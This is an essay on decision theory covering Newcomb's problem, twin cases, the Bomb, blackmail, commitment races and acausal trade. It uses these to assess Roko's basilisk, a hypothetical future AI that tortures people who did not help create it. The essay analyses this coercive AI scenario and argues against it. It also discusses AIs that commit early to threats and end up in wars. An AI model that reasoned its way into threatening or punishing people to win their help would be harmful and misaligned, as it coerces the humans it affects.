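Philosophers have mostly argued about this using Newcomb's problem, and they remain divided. *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (Oesterheld, 2017) cites a survey of professional philosophers in which about 30% favoured taking both boxes, about 20% favoured taking one, and nearly half gave some other answer. Specialists in decision theory were especially likely to favour taking both.

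### The boxes are already filled

Suppose a friend of the chooser can see into the closed box. Whatever he sees, he will tell her to take both boxes, because she will get $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000 if the closed box is full, and $1,000 instead of nothing if it is empty. She knows what he will say before he looks, so she can take both boxes without asking him. This is the case for causal decision theory (CDT), and it holds even if the predictor set up the boxes and died decades ago.

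One-boxers reply that they end up richer. With a predictor who is right 99% of the time, the results for 1,000 people of each kind would be roughly these:

| | Closed box full | Closed box empty | Average winnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 people who take one box | 990 get $1,000,000 each | 10 get nothing | $990,000 |
| 1,000 people who take both | 10 get $1,001,000 each | 990 get $1,000 each | $11,000 |

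One-boxers point to the last column. Two-boxers compare people who faced boxes with the same contents, and in each comparison the person who took both has $1,000 more. Lewis replied to the one-boxers that the predictor rewards irrationality. It gives most one-boxers a choice between $1,000,000 and $1,001,000, and they pick the smaller sum. Similarly, a billionaire could reward everyone who believes that Paris is in Ohio, and the belief would still be false even though acquiring it might be profitable.

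Lewis's answer explains how rational people could end up poorer, but it assumes that one-boxing is irrational. The billionaire also pays people for a mistake about something else, whereas the predictor responds only to the choice the woman is now making. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore propose to compare theories only on fair problems, in which the outcome depends on what the agent does or would do. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz objects, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, that followers of CDT won't accept Newcomb's problem as fair, because the outcome also depends on a box whose contents the chooser can't affect. Comparing winnings therefore doesn't settle the dispute, since each side has a way of comparing them that favors its own theory.

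### Deterministic twins

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith finds a different case more convincing, because nobody in it rewards odd behaviour. The chooser is a deterministic computer program, so the same inputs always produce the same behaviour, and it wants money only for itself. The authorities make an exact copy of the program, place the two far apart, and give them identical inputs. Each can either send the other $1,000,000 or take $1,000 for itself.

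If the program writes a sentence on the whiteboard in its simulated room, the same sentence appears on the copy's whiteboard. It could not make the two boards differ even if it were offered $10 million. So it can't take the $1,000 while the copy sends the million. Either both send the million and each gets $1,000,000, or both take the $1,000 and each gets $1,000.

A follower of CDT ignores this match. If it starts out 99% confident that the copy will take the $1,000, it values sending at 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,000 and taking at $11,000, so it takes the $1,000. Carlsmith objects that the program knows it will get $1,000,000 if it sends and $1,000 if it takes, so by following CDT it chooses using numbers it knows are wrong.

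A defender of CDT can reply that these numbers rank the options by what each would cause if everything beyond the program's control stayed the same. They are not forecasts, and after deciding to take the money the program also expects $1,000. Schwarz grants that twins who cooperate do better, but still thinks that a selfish twin should defect. He adds that we could get cooperation by changing what the twins want. In his version, two prisoners get 5 years each if both confess and 1 year each if neither does, while a lone confessor goes free and the other gets 10 years. If each cares equally about both sentences, staying silent means a total of 2 years instead of 10 when the other is silent, and 10 years either way when the other confesses. So even a follower of CDT has no reason to confess. This may explain why cooperating feels right to people, who rarely care only about themselves. But it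 doesn't answer Carlsmith, who stipulates that his program is selfish.

Arif Ahmed, a philosopher who defends evidential decision theory (EDT), has a case that involves no copy. Someone must choose between two bets on P, the proposition that the past state of the world was such as to cause her to take Bet 2. Bet 1 wins $10 if P is true and loses $1 if it is false. Bet 2 wins $1 if P is true and loses $10 if it is false. Bet 1 is $9 better either way, so a follower of CDT takes it. But taking Bet 1 shows that P is false, so she loses $1. If she had taken Bet 2, P would have been true and she would have won $1. Some causal decision theorists question whether this is a genuine decision problem. If it is, it seems a serious problem for CDT.

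None of this involves changing the past. Carlsmith compares it to an ordinary choice in a deterministic world, where people settle the future by choosing even though it is already fixed. In the same sense, the program settles what its earlier state was always going to lead to.

Carlsmith admits that the intuition is strongest for exact copies. If the copy differed slightly, the program could break the match by basing its choice on a trivial detail, such as the number of letters in its last sentence. A person and a superintelligence differ much more than that. If the woman writes a sentence on her whiteboard, she has no reason to think an AI will write the same one. The twins case therefore gives a reason to doubt that CDT is always right, but it doesn't show that her choice is linked to the AI's.

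### When an act is only bad news

EDT gives the intuitive answer about twins because it counts all the evidence that an act provides. Critics say that it counts too much. In a puzzle by Yudkowsky that Oesterheld quotes, a gene makes people likely to chew gum and also likely to die young of throat abscesses. Gum itself protects against the abscesses:

| | Has the gene | Lacks the gene |
|---|---|---|
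| Chews gum | 89% die | 8% die |
| Doesn't chew gum | 99% die | 11% die |

Suppose that 95% of gum-chewers have the gene, and only 5% of other people do. Then about 85% of chewers die young, against about 15% of the others. (Yudkowsky gives totals of 90% and 10%, but these are inconsistent with his table, in which no group of chewers could have a death rate above 89%.) Chewing gum is strong evidence that you will die young, so EDT seems to forbid it. That is clearly bad advice, because gum lowers the risk whether or not you have the gene. The smoking lesion has the same structure, except that the only benefit of smoking is pleasure.

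Defenders of EDT answer that the woman usually knows more about herself than these totals show. The gene presumably works by giving people a craving for gum, and she can notice whether she has one. (Philosophers call the craving a "tickle", hence the tickle defence.) Suppose 90% of people with the craving have the gene. Once she notices the craving, her credence that she has the gene is 90%, whether or not she then chews. Her risk of dying young is about 81% if she chews and 90% if she doesn't, so a follower of EDT chews.

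This defence works as long as she knows her own motives. If the gene changed how much she valued small pleasures without her noticing, her decision could still be evidence of whether she has the gene, and following EDT could lead her to the wrong choice.

People who favor EDT because it recommends taking one box face a problem. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, the philosopher William MacAskill (2019) imagines a predictor who knows only that Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take both. A Scottish chooser who knows that this is the predictor's only evidence learns nothing about the closed box from her own choice, so EDT recommends taking both. If people always knew everything a predictor had relied on, EDT would recommend taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem too, as CDT does.

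This does not seem to apply to the twins. The program can know everything about its motives and still not know what it will decide until it finishes the calculation. The copy's decision comes from the same calculation, so the result is still evidence of what the copy will decide. Self-knowledge removes links that come from a shared background, but it need not remove those that come from running the same reasoning.

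EDT has a further problem that self-knowledge doesn't solve. Yudkowsky and Soares describe an accurate predictor who sends a homeowner a letter asking for $1,000. The predictor sends it if the house has termites or if the owner would pay on receiving it, but not if both are true. Termites do $1,000,000 of damage. Once the letter arrives, paying would show that the house has no termites, so a follower of EDT pays. Suppose that 10 houses in 1,000 have termites. If all the owners are payers, 990 of them receive letters and pay a total of $990,000. If none are, only the 10 owners with termites receive letters. Ten houses have termites in both cases, so paying attracts letters without preventing any termite damage.

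### Similar reasoners far away

Oesterheld's paper is the most developed case for acting on correlations, and it begins with a game from the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter. Twenty people who can't communicate each choose C or D. A player who chooses C gives each of the other 19 players $2, and one who chooses D gets $5. Each player gets $38 if everyone chooses C and $5 if everyone chooses D. Whatever the others do, a player gets $5 more by choosing D, so a follower of CDT chooses D.

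The players know that they think alike about strange problems. A player who chooses C should therefore expect more of the others to choose C. If choosing C raises her estimate of each other player's chance of choosing C by d, she expects to gain 19 × $2 × d = $38d and gives up $5. C is better if d is above about 13 percentage points.

Oesterheld thinks that people on Earth rarely meet this condition. But if the universe is vast enough, or if there are many universes, there are probably an enormous number of thinkers, some of whom reason about such problems as we do. Their goals differ, and each can sometimes do a great deal for the others' goals while giving up little progress toward its own. In his example, someone who cares only about reducing suffering lives in a world with hardly any left. She can advance her own goal by 1 more unit or other people's goals by 100. If she chooses to help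 the others, she has evidence that distant thinkers in the opposite position are relieving suffering in their own worlds.

Each link can be weak because there are so many. If her choice makes each of a billion thinkers one percentage point more likely to cooperate, she can expect 10 million more of them to do so. Oesterheld argues that this differs from Pascal's mugging, where everything depends on a single tiny chance. If about 1 in 1,000 of the million balls in a box are blue, a single draw will probably not produce a blue one, but the box almost certainly contains many. His argument requires the links to be largely independent. If there is a 1% chance that she influences all the thinkers and a 99% chance that she influences none, everything again depends on a single small chance.

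He considers several objections:

- Her choice may be linked only to those of near-copies, who would share her values and so need no bargain. Oesterheld replies that agents with very different goals can use the same method of deciding.
- Some agents may tend to do the opposite of what she does. Oesterheld doesn't expect them to be common, because evolution would have little reason to produce minds that reason as she does and then reverse the conclusion.
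- Distant agents have different options and wants, so it is unclear what would count as cooperating with them. Oesterheld concedes that this makes the probabilities hard to assign, and recommends giving some weight to everyone's goals.

The last objection seems the most serious. In the twin case, both twins have the same options. Here, someone has to guess what unknown beings want and how much her own choice reveals about their choices, and nobody can measure either. A person who would cooperate with her exact copy can still think the argument gives very little practical guidance.

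### Is a person's choice linked to an AI's?

Oesterheld also gives a rule for deciding when choices are linked. If a person acts only for a certain reason, her choice is no evidence of what agents without that reason will do. For example, if Anna bandages her right arm because it is bleeding, she has evidence that other people bandage their wounds, but not that they bandage healthy arms.

The woman and the AI have very different reasons. She would help to avoid torture, while the AI would punish her to have received more help. If she gives money because an article frightened her, her donation is evidence that other frightened people give money, but it is almost no evidence about the AI. Oesterheld compares such cases to a wet lawn, which is no longer a sign of rain if a sprinkler has been running. Similarly, the article already explains her donation, so the AI's policy isn't needed to explain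 it.

Her reasoning could still match the AI's on one question, if both ask whether it makes sense to carry out threats against people in the past. If she refuses to help because she has concluded that such threats are pointless, and she thinks that careful reasoners tend to agree, her refusal is some evidence that the AI will reach the same conclusion. A link of this kind can therefore count in favour of refusing.

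When the stakes are large, even a weak link can be enough. If the AI values her help a million times as much as it would lose by punishing her, punishment could be worthwhile even if it raised the chance of her helping by only about one in a million. An AI dealing with billions of people could rely on such small effects adding up, much as in Oesterheld's argument, if each person detected its policy separately. But if they all rely on the same few writers, those writers' mistakes affect everyone at once, and the large number of people gives the AI much less assurance.

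Knowledge can also break the link between an agent's choice and the choices of others. In one of Oesterheld's examples, a player in Hofstadter's game is about to post her choice of C when a postal worker, who predicts the players almost perfectly, tells her that 18 of the other 19 will choose D. Her own choice now gives her hardly any further evidence about theirs. An AI that has read the records gets even less evidence from its choice about what people did. Oesterheld would have the player commit to C before hearing the prediction, and he favours an updateless theory, under which she would choose C even if she had made no such commitment. The dispute is therefore again about whether an agent should ever act on a link that its own evidence has already broken.

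### What if the procedure had given another answer?

Functional decision theory allows a choice to matter through what it does not cause, and it is also meant to avoid EDT's mistakes about gum and termites. Critics have questioned whether its instructions are clear and objected to what they recommend. Schwarz refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a philosophy journal and recommended major revisions, but the editors rejected it. Another defence of the theory, *Cheating Death in Damascus*, appeared in *The Journal of Philosophy* in 2020.

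A follower of the theory asks what would happen if her decision procedure gave a different output. But the procedure is a mathematical function, so supposing that it gives an output it doesn't give is like supposing that 7 + 5 = 13. In standard logic, anything follows from a contradiction. So if the procedure in fact outputs "take one box", supposing that it outputs "take both" implies that the closed box is empty, that it is full and, as Schwarz says, that it contains a round square. The theory needs a rule for which facts to change and which to keep in such a supposition, and so far it has none.

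Abram Demski, an AI researcher who commented on a draft of MacAskill's critique, agrees that the difficulty is serious. But he replies that CDT has a similar gap, because it starts from a map of causes and doesn't explain where the map comes from. He adds that a robot playing against an exact simulation of itself might find it easier to learn that it controls the simulation than that the two are causally separate. That is fair, but people have had far more practice at working out causes. Schwarz himself suggests that the agent could avoid the problem by supposing "I am the kind of agent who chooses this", which is at least possible.

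MacAskill argues that there is also no fact about which systems run the same procedure. His example is a foreign calculator that works like ours, except that it prints a minus sign where ours leaves it out and leaves it out where ours prints it. The two calculators compute different things if the sign means "negative" there, but the same thing in different notation if it means "positive", and nothing inside the machines determines which it means. If he is right, there is also no fact about whether a predictor has run the chooser's procedure, and so none about whether she should take one box.

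*Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems*, a post defending the theory, illustrates the link with someone who works out that 34 + 42 is 76, as a calculator would. The link is clear enough for sums but not for the woman who imagines a vengeful AI, because she may picture the AI's conclusion without working through anything like its reasoning. If so, she is more like someone who guesses 76, and functional decision theory gives the AI no reason to treat her guess as a copy of its decision.

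MacAskill also objects that the theory makes too much depend on small differences. Suppose a physical trait causes people to take one box and also, by a blind process, causes money to be in it. Under the theory, this case is like the smoking lesion, so people should take both boxes. If someone instead inspects the trait and puts the money in because of what she sees, the theory presumably implies that people should take one box. MacAskill finds it implausible that the right choice should change when the process becomes enough like a predictor. Demski would treat answering this objection as a requirement for a better version of the theory, and he doubts that anyone should take one box when the prediction is very crude.

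Schwarz gives an example that closely resembles the AI's situation. A man knows that having children would make him miserable. He has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed functional decision theory. If the theory recommended against having children, he would probably not exist, and he prefers a miserable life to none. So the theory recommends that he have children. Yet he already exists, and he could decline and be happy. Similarly, Roko's AI would spend resources on punishments in order to have been created sooner, although the date of its creation is already fixed.

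### The Bomb

In MacAskill's best-known objection, the theory recommends a horrible death. A woman must take one of two open boxes. The left box visibly contains a bomb that will burn her to death if she takes that box. The right box is empty, and taking it costs $100. A predictor, now long dead, simulated her and put a bomb in the left box if it predicted that she would take the right one, but otherwise left the box empty. Its error rate is one in a trillion trillion (10²⁴). It left a note saying it had predicted that she would take the right box. She is the last person in the universe, so her choice can't affect her reputation or anyone else's behaviour.

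Followers of CDT and followers of EDT both pay the $100. A follower of functional decision theory takes Left. She reasons that if her procedure output "Left", the simulation would have done so too, and there would almost certainly be no bomb.

Let e be the predictor's failure rate and L the loss from burning to death, in dollars. A woman who always takes Left will find a bomb there only if the predictor was wrong about her, so her average loss is e × L. A woman who takes Right whenever she sees a bomb loses (1 − e) × $100 on average. If L is $10 million, always taking Left is the better policy when the predictor errs less than about once in 100,000 cases. With e = 10⁻²⁴, it is better unless burning to death is worse than losing about 10²⁶ dollars.

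The woman looking at the bomb, however, loses L if she takes Left and $100 if she takes Right. MacAskill thinks that taking Left would violate a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs, under which someone who is certain what each option would give her should take the one that gives her the most.

Demski answers that she is like a gambler who made an excellent bet and lost. Of a trillion trillion people with her policy, all but about one save $100, and her being the exception doesn't count against the policy. But a gambler who has lost can't take the bet back, whereas she can still pay $100 and live. Demski gives a reason to favor the policy before the prediction is made, but doesn't explain why she should still judge it from that point.

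Other defenders object that the case doesn't specify what the simulation saw. If it saw an empty left box, it would take Left, so a real bomb means that the predictor made a mistake. Paying the $100 is then the best response to a bomb, even from an updateless standpoint, because the prediction wasn't based on how she responds to one. If the simulation saw a bomb, the woman can't be sure that she isn't the simulation. But this gives her no reason to take Left if she cares only about her own body, since nothing she does as a simulation would matter to her. Anyone in this situation in real life should also suspect that the predictor is less accurate than she believes. The case therefore needs careful wording, but in the version where the simulation saw a bomb, the theory still requires her to take Left and burn, which most people will find very hard to accept.

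### Advice about commitments

One proposal for ending this dispute is to read these theories as advice about which commitments to have. Suppose the predictor will simulate the woman next week. If she commits now to taking Left, this will cause the predictor to leave out the bomb, except in about one case in a trillion trillion. A follower of CDT can agree that this is a good commitment, if the woman accepts the tiny risk of burning. On this reading, taking a box with a bomb in it is still irrational, even when it follows from a commitment that was rational to make.

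MacAskill similarly suggests that the standard for which acts are right might differ from the standard for which habits to have. A chess game, for example, is won by checkmate, but players get there by following other rules, such as not bringing the queen out too early. He complains that Yudkowsky and Soares never make clear whether their theory is meant as a standard for acts or for habits.

The proposal removes much of the disagreement, some of which was perhaps only about the word "rational", but it leaves two problems. An actual commitment can't affect copies or predictions made before it. To cover those, a person has to act on commitments she would have made earlier but never did.

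It is also unclear which earlier standpoint an agent should choose from. Carlsmith asks whether she should choose as she would have wanted to before the prediction was made, in childhood, or before she was born and knew anything about the world. Each standpoint could favour a different policy, and the theories don't specify which to use.

Both problems apply to Roko's AI. It came into existence too late to make a real commitment, so it would have to honour one it only imagines having made while the woman's decision was still open. Someone who would pay the driver in Parfit's desert because they see that keeping promises is useful can consistently reject the idea of honouring imaginary commitments.

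### Objections to the threat and objections to everything

Some of these objections would end all acausal reasoning, while others leave it standing and remove only the AI's reason to punish:

| Objection | The AI's threat | Cooperation with an exact copy |
|---|---|---|
| Only causal effects are reasons for choosing | Fails | Fails, unless the agent cares about the copy |
| An agent should take the best payoff once it is certain of them all | Fails after the AI reads the records | Survives |
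| Nobody can say what follows from an output that a procedure doesn't give | Loses the support of functional decision theory | Survives under EDT |
| A person's choice isn't closely enough linked to the AI's | Fails | Survives |

The second objection is the most useful against Roko, because someone can accept it without rejecting the argument from twins. Guaranteed Payoffs doesn't apply to the program, which is uncertain what its copy will do, but it does apply to the AI, which already knows that the woman refused and what it would give up by punishing her. The third objection is weaker than it looks, because an updateless version of EDT could recommend punishment without supposing anything impossible. It would only need the AI's policy, judged from before the AI read the records, to be good evidence of what people did. The case against Roko therefore rests on the fourth objection, which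 doesn't depend on which decision theory is correct.

CDT would remove the threat entirely, but few people can be certain that CDT is right. MacAskill, Oesterheld and colleagues have argued that someone who is unsure should often follow EDT, because more is at stake if EDT is true. Suppose that cooperating with distant reasoners loses 1 unit if CDT is right and gains 1,000 if EDT is right. Someone who gives EDT a credence of only 5% then expects to gain about 49 units by cooperating. This argument assumes that we can compare gains across the two theories, and it shares some of the weaknesses of Pascal's wager. An AI could reason the same way about updateless choice, and so take the case for punishing seriously even while thinking it probably mistaken. But it would gain nothing from a policy of punishing unless the people it meant to influence could predict that policy.

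## Should a rational agent give in to such a threat?

If people can predict the AI well enough for an acausal threat to reach them, they are in much the same position as victims of ordinary blackmail. Giving in may be better than being punished, but nobody would bother to make threats if people never gave in.

### When threatening pays

Say the threatener gains 100 units if its target pays, and loses 10 by carrying out the threat if she doesn't. If she gives in with probability p, threatening her is worth

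100p − 10(1 − p) = 110p − 10

to the threatener on average. This is above zero only if p is more than 1/11, or about 9%. A threatener that expects her to refuse more than ten times in eleven therefore has no motive to threaten her.

Suppose the target of a threat loses 100 if she gives in and 1,000 if she is punished for refusing. Once she has been threatened, she saves 900 by giving in. But if the threatener foresees her policy, she loses 100 if she always gives in and nothing if she always refuses, because then she is never threatened.

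Refusing to give in works less well when the threatener loses little by carrying out the threat. If it loses only 0.01 units, it profits as long as the target gives in more than about once in 10,000 times. If it enjoys punishing people, it has a motive to do so whatever the target's policy is.

Refusing also works less well when the threatener can't tell refusers from people who will give in. Suppose it faces 100 people and expects 15 to give in. If it threatens everyone, it gains 100 units from each of the 15 and loses 10 by punishing each of the other 85, for a net gain of 650. The 85 are then punished because the 15 made the threat worthwhile. If six of the 15 refused instead, the threatener would lose 10 units overall and have no reason to threaten anyone. So a refuser is safe only if the threatener can recognise her as one, or if enough other people refuse too.

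### Refusing with the letter in hand

Yudkowsky and Soares apply functional decision theory to a blackmailer who has information that would incriminate both her and her victim. She has a program that would publish it, costing each of them $1,000,000. Once the program is running, only a $1,000 payment from the victim within 24 hours can stop it. She therefore starts it only if she predicts that the victim will pay.

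Followers of causal and evidential decision theory pay when the blackmailer's letter arrives, because losing $1,000 is better than losing $1,000,000. The blackmailer sends them letters because she can foresee that they will pay. Beforehand, they would gladly have paid for a way to bind themselves to refuse. A follower of functional decision theory refuses without having bound herself, even while holding the letter, because she reasons that a blackmailer who foresaw her refusal would probably never have written.

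She still refuses if the blackmailer occasionally makes mistakes. If the blackmailer wrongly expects a refuser to pay in 0.09% of cases, refusers lose 0.0009 × $1,000,000 = $900 on average, while payers lose $1,000. The break-even error rate is 0.1%, and above that she should pay according to the theory. (The paper gives 0.011% as a rate at which she pays, presumably a slip for 0.11%.) A refuser who does get a letter loses the full $1,000,000, and she knows when she refuses that the blackmailer misjudged her.

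Schwarz thinks refusing to pay is absurd. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, he imagines someone who can escape ruin by paying a blackmailer $1, and who is certain that she will never be in such a situation again. He argues that she should obviously pay. People who refuse may get blackmailed less often, but she is already being blackmailed and can no longer avoid it.

The theory is a little less extreme than this suggests. If ruin is as bad as losing $1,000,000, it recommends refusing only if the blackmailer mistakenly targets someone who would refuse in fewer than one in a million cases. No human blackmailer is that reliable, so in real life she should pay the dollar, according to the theory. But Schwarz stipulates an extremely reliable blackmailer, so under the theory she must accept ruin to save $1.

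### Judging the policy instead of the act

Yudkowsky and Soares reply that refusers do better overall. Schwarz answers that this depends on which people we compare. Those who pay end up $999,000 better off than refusers among people who have received the $1,000 demand, but refusers do better among everyone the blackmailer might have picked, because she mostly leaves them alone. He accepts that an engineer who wanted an agent to do well over its whole life would care about the second comparison. But the engineer's best choice would still depend on the agent's surroundings, since somebody might set out to punish followers of functional decision theory. Yudkowsky and Soares exclude such cases as unfair, but they admit that they can't yet define fairness precisely.

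An engineer could also build an agent that refuses blackmail without using a new decision theory. Schwarz suggests building a follower of CDT with a vengeful streak. If she would value seeing the blackmailer exposed at more than $999,000, she will prefer to refuse, and a blackmailer who knows this will leave her alone. The desire has to be real, so she would still be ruined if the blackmailer misjudged her, but at least she would be doing what she wanted.

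A commenter on Schwarz's post defended the theory differently, arguing that the person reading the letter might be only a hypothetical version of herself whom the blackmailer is considering while deciding whether to write. Schwarz replied that he is sure he is real and that nothing he does could make him hypothetical.

The argument about policies gives a good reason to become someone who refuses, but it doesn't show that a person who has already received the letter should refuse and be ruined. Schwarz concedes that neither side can prove its verdict from premises the other accepts.

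The woman who fears the basilisk is in a better position, however, because she has received no letter. She has to infer whether the AI threatens people like her from what it would gain. If she knows she would refuse, and the AI can foresee that, she has ordinary evidence that no threat is aimed at her. Even a follower of CDT can use this evidence, so Schwarz's objection has much less force here. The same reasoning gives someone who expects to give in some reason to think she is a target.

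### Who commits first?

So far the threatener has adapted to its target. It might instead threaten everyone, however they would respond, and leave them to adapt. The first number in each cell is the threatener's gain or loss, and the second is the woman's.

| | She pays if threatened | She never pays |
|---|---|---|
| It threatens everyone regardless | 100, −100 | −10, −1,000 |
| It threatens only people who would pay | 100, −100 | 0, 0 |

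If the threatener picks only people who would pay, the target should never pay. If it threatens everyone regardless, she should pay, because paying loses her 100 and refusing loses her 1,000. Each side would like its own policy to be fixed, so that the other has to adapt to it.

Suppose a fraction r of targets look at the threatener's policy before choosing their own and pay if they see that it won't change, while the rest always refuse. Threatening everyone is then worth 110r − 10, so it is worthwhile if r is above 1/11, the same threshold as before. Whether the woman should refuse depends on u, her credence that the threatener will ignore her policy. Her expected loss is u × 1,000 if she refuses and 100 if she pays, so she should refuse if u is below 10%.

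This gives both sides a reason to fix their policies early. In *The "Commitment Races" problem*, Daniel Kokotajlo (2019) described the danger for agents who choose only by expected consequences, regardless of how their options came about. Such agents are bullies, because they threaten whenever they expect the victim to yield, and also cowards, because they yield to any credible threat unless their reputation is at stake. In the game of chicken, two drivers head towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who visibly throws her steering wheel out of the window wins, unless the other driver has just done the same, in which case they crash.

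An agent gives way to commitments it learns about before making its own, no matter when those commitments were made. An AI that doesn't exist yet could therefore count as committing first, if the woman worked out its policy before choosing hers. This makes some sense of Yudkowsky's advice in 2010 not to think about distant blackmailers in detail.

The race rewards agents for committing before they have thought things through. Kokotajlo imagines two AIs that each decide, early on, to punish anyone who bullies them. One counts it as bullying to demand more than the Nash bargaining solution, which maximizes the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have got. When they meet years later, these commitments lock them into a war.

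These two standards of fairness can differ considerably. Suppose two agents are dividing 10 coins. One values every coin equally, and the other has no use for more than five. Under the Nash solution, each gets five. Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, each gets two thirds of the most it could use, so the first gets 6.67 and the second 3.33. If each agent insists on the standard that favours it, their demands add up to 11.67 coins, so no division can satisfy both, even though each demand is fair by one of the standards.

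*The Commitment Races problem* also considers the objection that threats and costly fights are fairly rare among people. Kokotajlo answers that an AI could make a devastating commitment just by altering its code, whereas people find it hard to bind themselves at all. He mentions a friend who, as a toddler, threatened to hold her breath until her parents gave her sweets, and asks what would have happened if she had been able to commit to it. He isn't certain that commitment races will be a serious problem, but he thinks the stakes justify much more work on them.

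### Giving in some of the time

Yudkowsky replied that only agents who give way to anyone who looks committed would get caught in such a race. His example was the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split $10 and the other accepts or rejects. If she rejects, both get nothing. If she would accept anything above zero, the first player can demand $9.99, but if she rejects every unfair split, small disagreements about what is fair lose them the whole $10.

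Yudkowsky's solution is to accept unfair demands, but not always. If $5 is the fair share and the proposer demands $6, she accepts with a probability slightly below 5/6. The proposer then expects slightly less than $6 × 5/6 = $5, so he would have done better to ask for $5. In general, she accepts a demand for d dollars with a probability just below 5/d:

| Proposer demands | She accepts just under | Proposer expects just under | She expects just under |
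|---|---|---|---|
| $6 | 83% | $5 | $3.33 |
| $7 | 71% | $5 | $2.14 |
| $8 | 63% | $5 | $1.25 |
| $9 | 56% | $5 | $0.56 |

It makes no difference whether the proposer committed to his demand before she thought about the game. Even if he engraves "$9" on a rock and leaves it in his place, he will still get less than $5 on average.

The strategy also handles honest disagreement fairly well. Suppose each player thinks she deserves $6. When one demands $6, the other thinks she should get only $4 and accepts a little less than 67% of the time. They lose about a third of their deals, whereas two agents who always rejected offers they considered unfair would lose all of them.

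Mikhail Samin, in *how to give in to threats without incentivizing them*, extends the idea to threats in general. The target gives in just rarely enough that the threatener doesn't gain by threatening, and she refuses if she doesn't know what the threatener stands to gain. In the threat game at the start of this section, she would give in slightly less than one time in 11. If somebody threatens her anyway, she loses about 918 on average, which is not much better than the 1,000 she would lose by always refusing. Giving in sometimes is more useful in the ultimatum game because the players have $10 to share, while a pure threat creates nothing that both sides could want.

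Readers of Samin's post found several difficulties:

- If the proposer can make a second offer, he can demand $9 first and fall back on an even split. Against someone who accepts the first demand half the time, he averages $7. She could refuse all second offers, but then she would miss good deals when he has honestly changed his mind.
- A driver swerves for a boulder in the road. If people give way to boulders but not to threateners, threateners have a reason to make themselves as mindless as boulders. Samin answers that we should swerve for natural boulders and not for those that somebody put there to make us swerve. That requires knowing where the boulder came from.
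- The threatener can reason in the same way as the target. A researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies conflict between AI systems, pointed out that both sides gain by having a policy that ignores the other's.

The last difficulty is the most serious. The target has some advantages. For instance, targets can cooperate with one another, and a threatener that ignores refusals loses 10 units on every refuser. But each refuser loses 1,000, so she has far more reason to back down. Kokotajlo agreed with Yudkowsky that properly rational agents would probably avoid commitment races, but he was not confident that the AIs people build would be rational in that way. Yudkowsky said that he was describing what a solution should look like and could not derive one from first principles.

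### What separates a threat from a trade?

People who refuse acausal threats may still want the benefits of acausal trade, in which agents who can't communicate help each other because each predicts the other's policy. They may not be able to refuse one and keep the other, since in both cases one agent does what the other wants because of how it expects the other to respond.

On the usual account, a trade makes people better off than they would otherwise have been, and a threat makes them worse off, but it is hard to decide what "otherwise" means. Suppose a lifeguard demands $1,000 to rescue a swimmer. He is offering her a chance to live if we compare him with an empty beach, but threatening to let her drown if we compare him with a lifeguard who does his job. With ordinary blackmail, we can use as a baseline what would have happened if the blackmailer had never got in touch. In the acausal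 case nobody gets in touch, so we need a different baseline.

Two candidates are a world without the AI and a world in which the AI exists but doesn't care who helped. Suppose an ordinary person's life is worth 0 units without the AI and 100 under an AI that treats everyone alike. Consider three ways of treating people who refused to help:

| What refusers get | Compared with no AI | Compared with an AI that ignores who helped |
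|---|---|---|
| Torture (−1,000) | Worse off | Worse off |
| No share in the benefits (0) | No change | Worse off |
| The same as everyone else (100) | Better off | No change |

The choice of baseline matters in the second row, where an AI that shares its benefits only with those who helped is offering a trade by one baseline and making a threat by the other. But Roko's AI tortures people who refuse to help, which leaves them worse off by both baselines. So someone can refuse to give in to the basilisk without first settling which baseline is right in general.

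Thinking about policies also gives an agent a reason to treat trades and threats differently. She can ask of every proposal whether being known to accept such deals leaves her better or worse off, so the distinction is not arbitrary. If she gives up 100 units in a trade and gets 150 back, she wants to attract such offers. If she gives up 100 to avoid losing 1,000, she would rather nobody had thought her worth threatening.

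The test gives sensible answers in some awkward cases. A bank's warning that it will repossess a house sounds like a threat, and a commenter on Samin's post worried that people who ignore threats would lose their homes. But nobody lends to people who are known to ignore such warnings, so a borrower is better off heeding them. The bank also repossesses houses to get its money back, and would want to do so even if no other borrower heard about it. By contrast, Roko's AI would gain nothing from punishing people except influence over those who foresaw the punishment.

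Criminal law is a harder case for refusing threats. A thief would be better off if the police thought he couldn't be deterred and so didn't threaten him. Samin thinks that threats of punishment meant only to deter would not work on smarter people. Another commenter objected that the state would punish them anyway, since other people are watching. The objection seems right, and it shows that an individual's policy of refusal can fail when the threatener has an audience. An AI that punishes people for failing to help create it has no such audience, because everyone it wanted to influence has already chosen.

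Threateners can also blur the distinction on purpose. Someone could build an AI that enjoys punishing refusers, so that punishing them is in its own interest. Samin would still count this as a threat because someone gave the AI that desire to influence people. His test therefore depends on how the AI came to have the desire, which Kokotajlo's bullies and cowards ignore by definition.

### Norms among distant civilisations

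An AI might have to consider more than its own victims. Critch (2023) argues in *acausal normalcy* that people worry too much about bargains with a single frightening partner. If acausal relations are possible, a civilisation has them with a vast number of others. It would do better to work out what most of them would approve of than to deal with each in turn. Civilisations could also agree on norms and refuse trades that break them.

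Critch expects many of these norms to concern boundaries, such as a person's skin, the fence around a garden or a national border. Civilisations of many kinds have boundaries, so strangers can easily arrive independently at a rule against crossing them without consent. On this view, an AI that tortured people to extract their help would be breaking one of the most widely shared norms. Critch thinks moral philosophers have been working out such norms, very roughly, for a long time.

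The technical part of Critch's argument explains how agents who can't communicate could agree on anything. In popular stories, each agent simulates the other, which is simulating it, and so on without end. Critch proposes that they write proofs about each other instead, and cites a theorem called Payor's lemma. Let x be the statement "both sides keep the agreement". Suppose the agents are built to keep the agreement whenever they can prove that x would be true if x were provable. The lemma, which has a six-line proof, then shows that they do keep it.

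But the lemma also holds if x is the statement "one side threatens and the other gives in". It shows that distant agents could reach an agreement without infinite regress, and leaves open whether the agreement would be decent.

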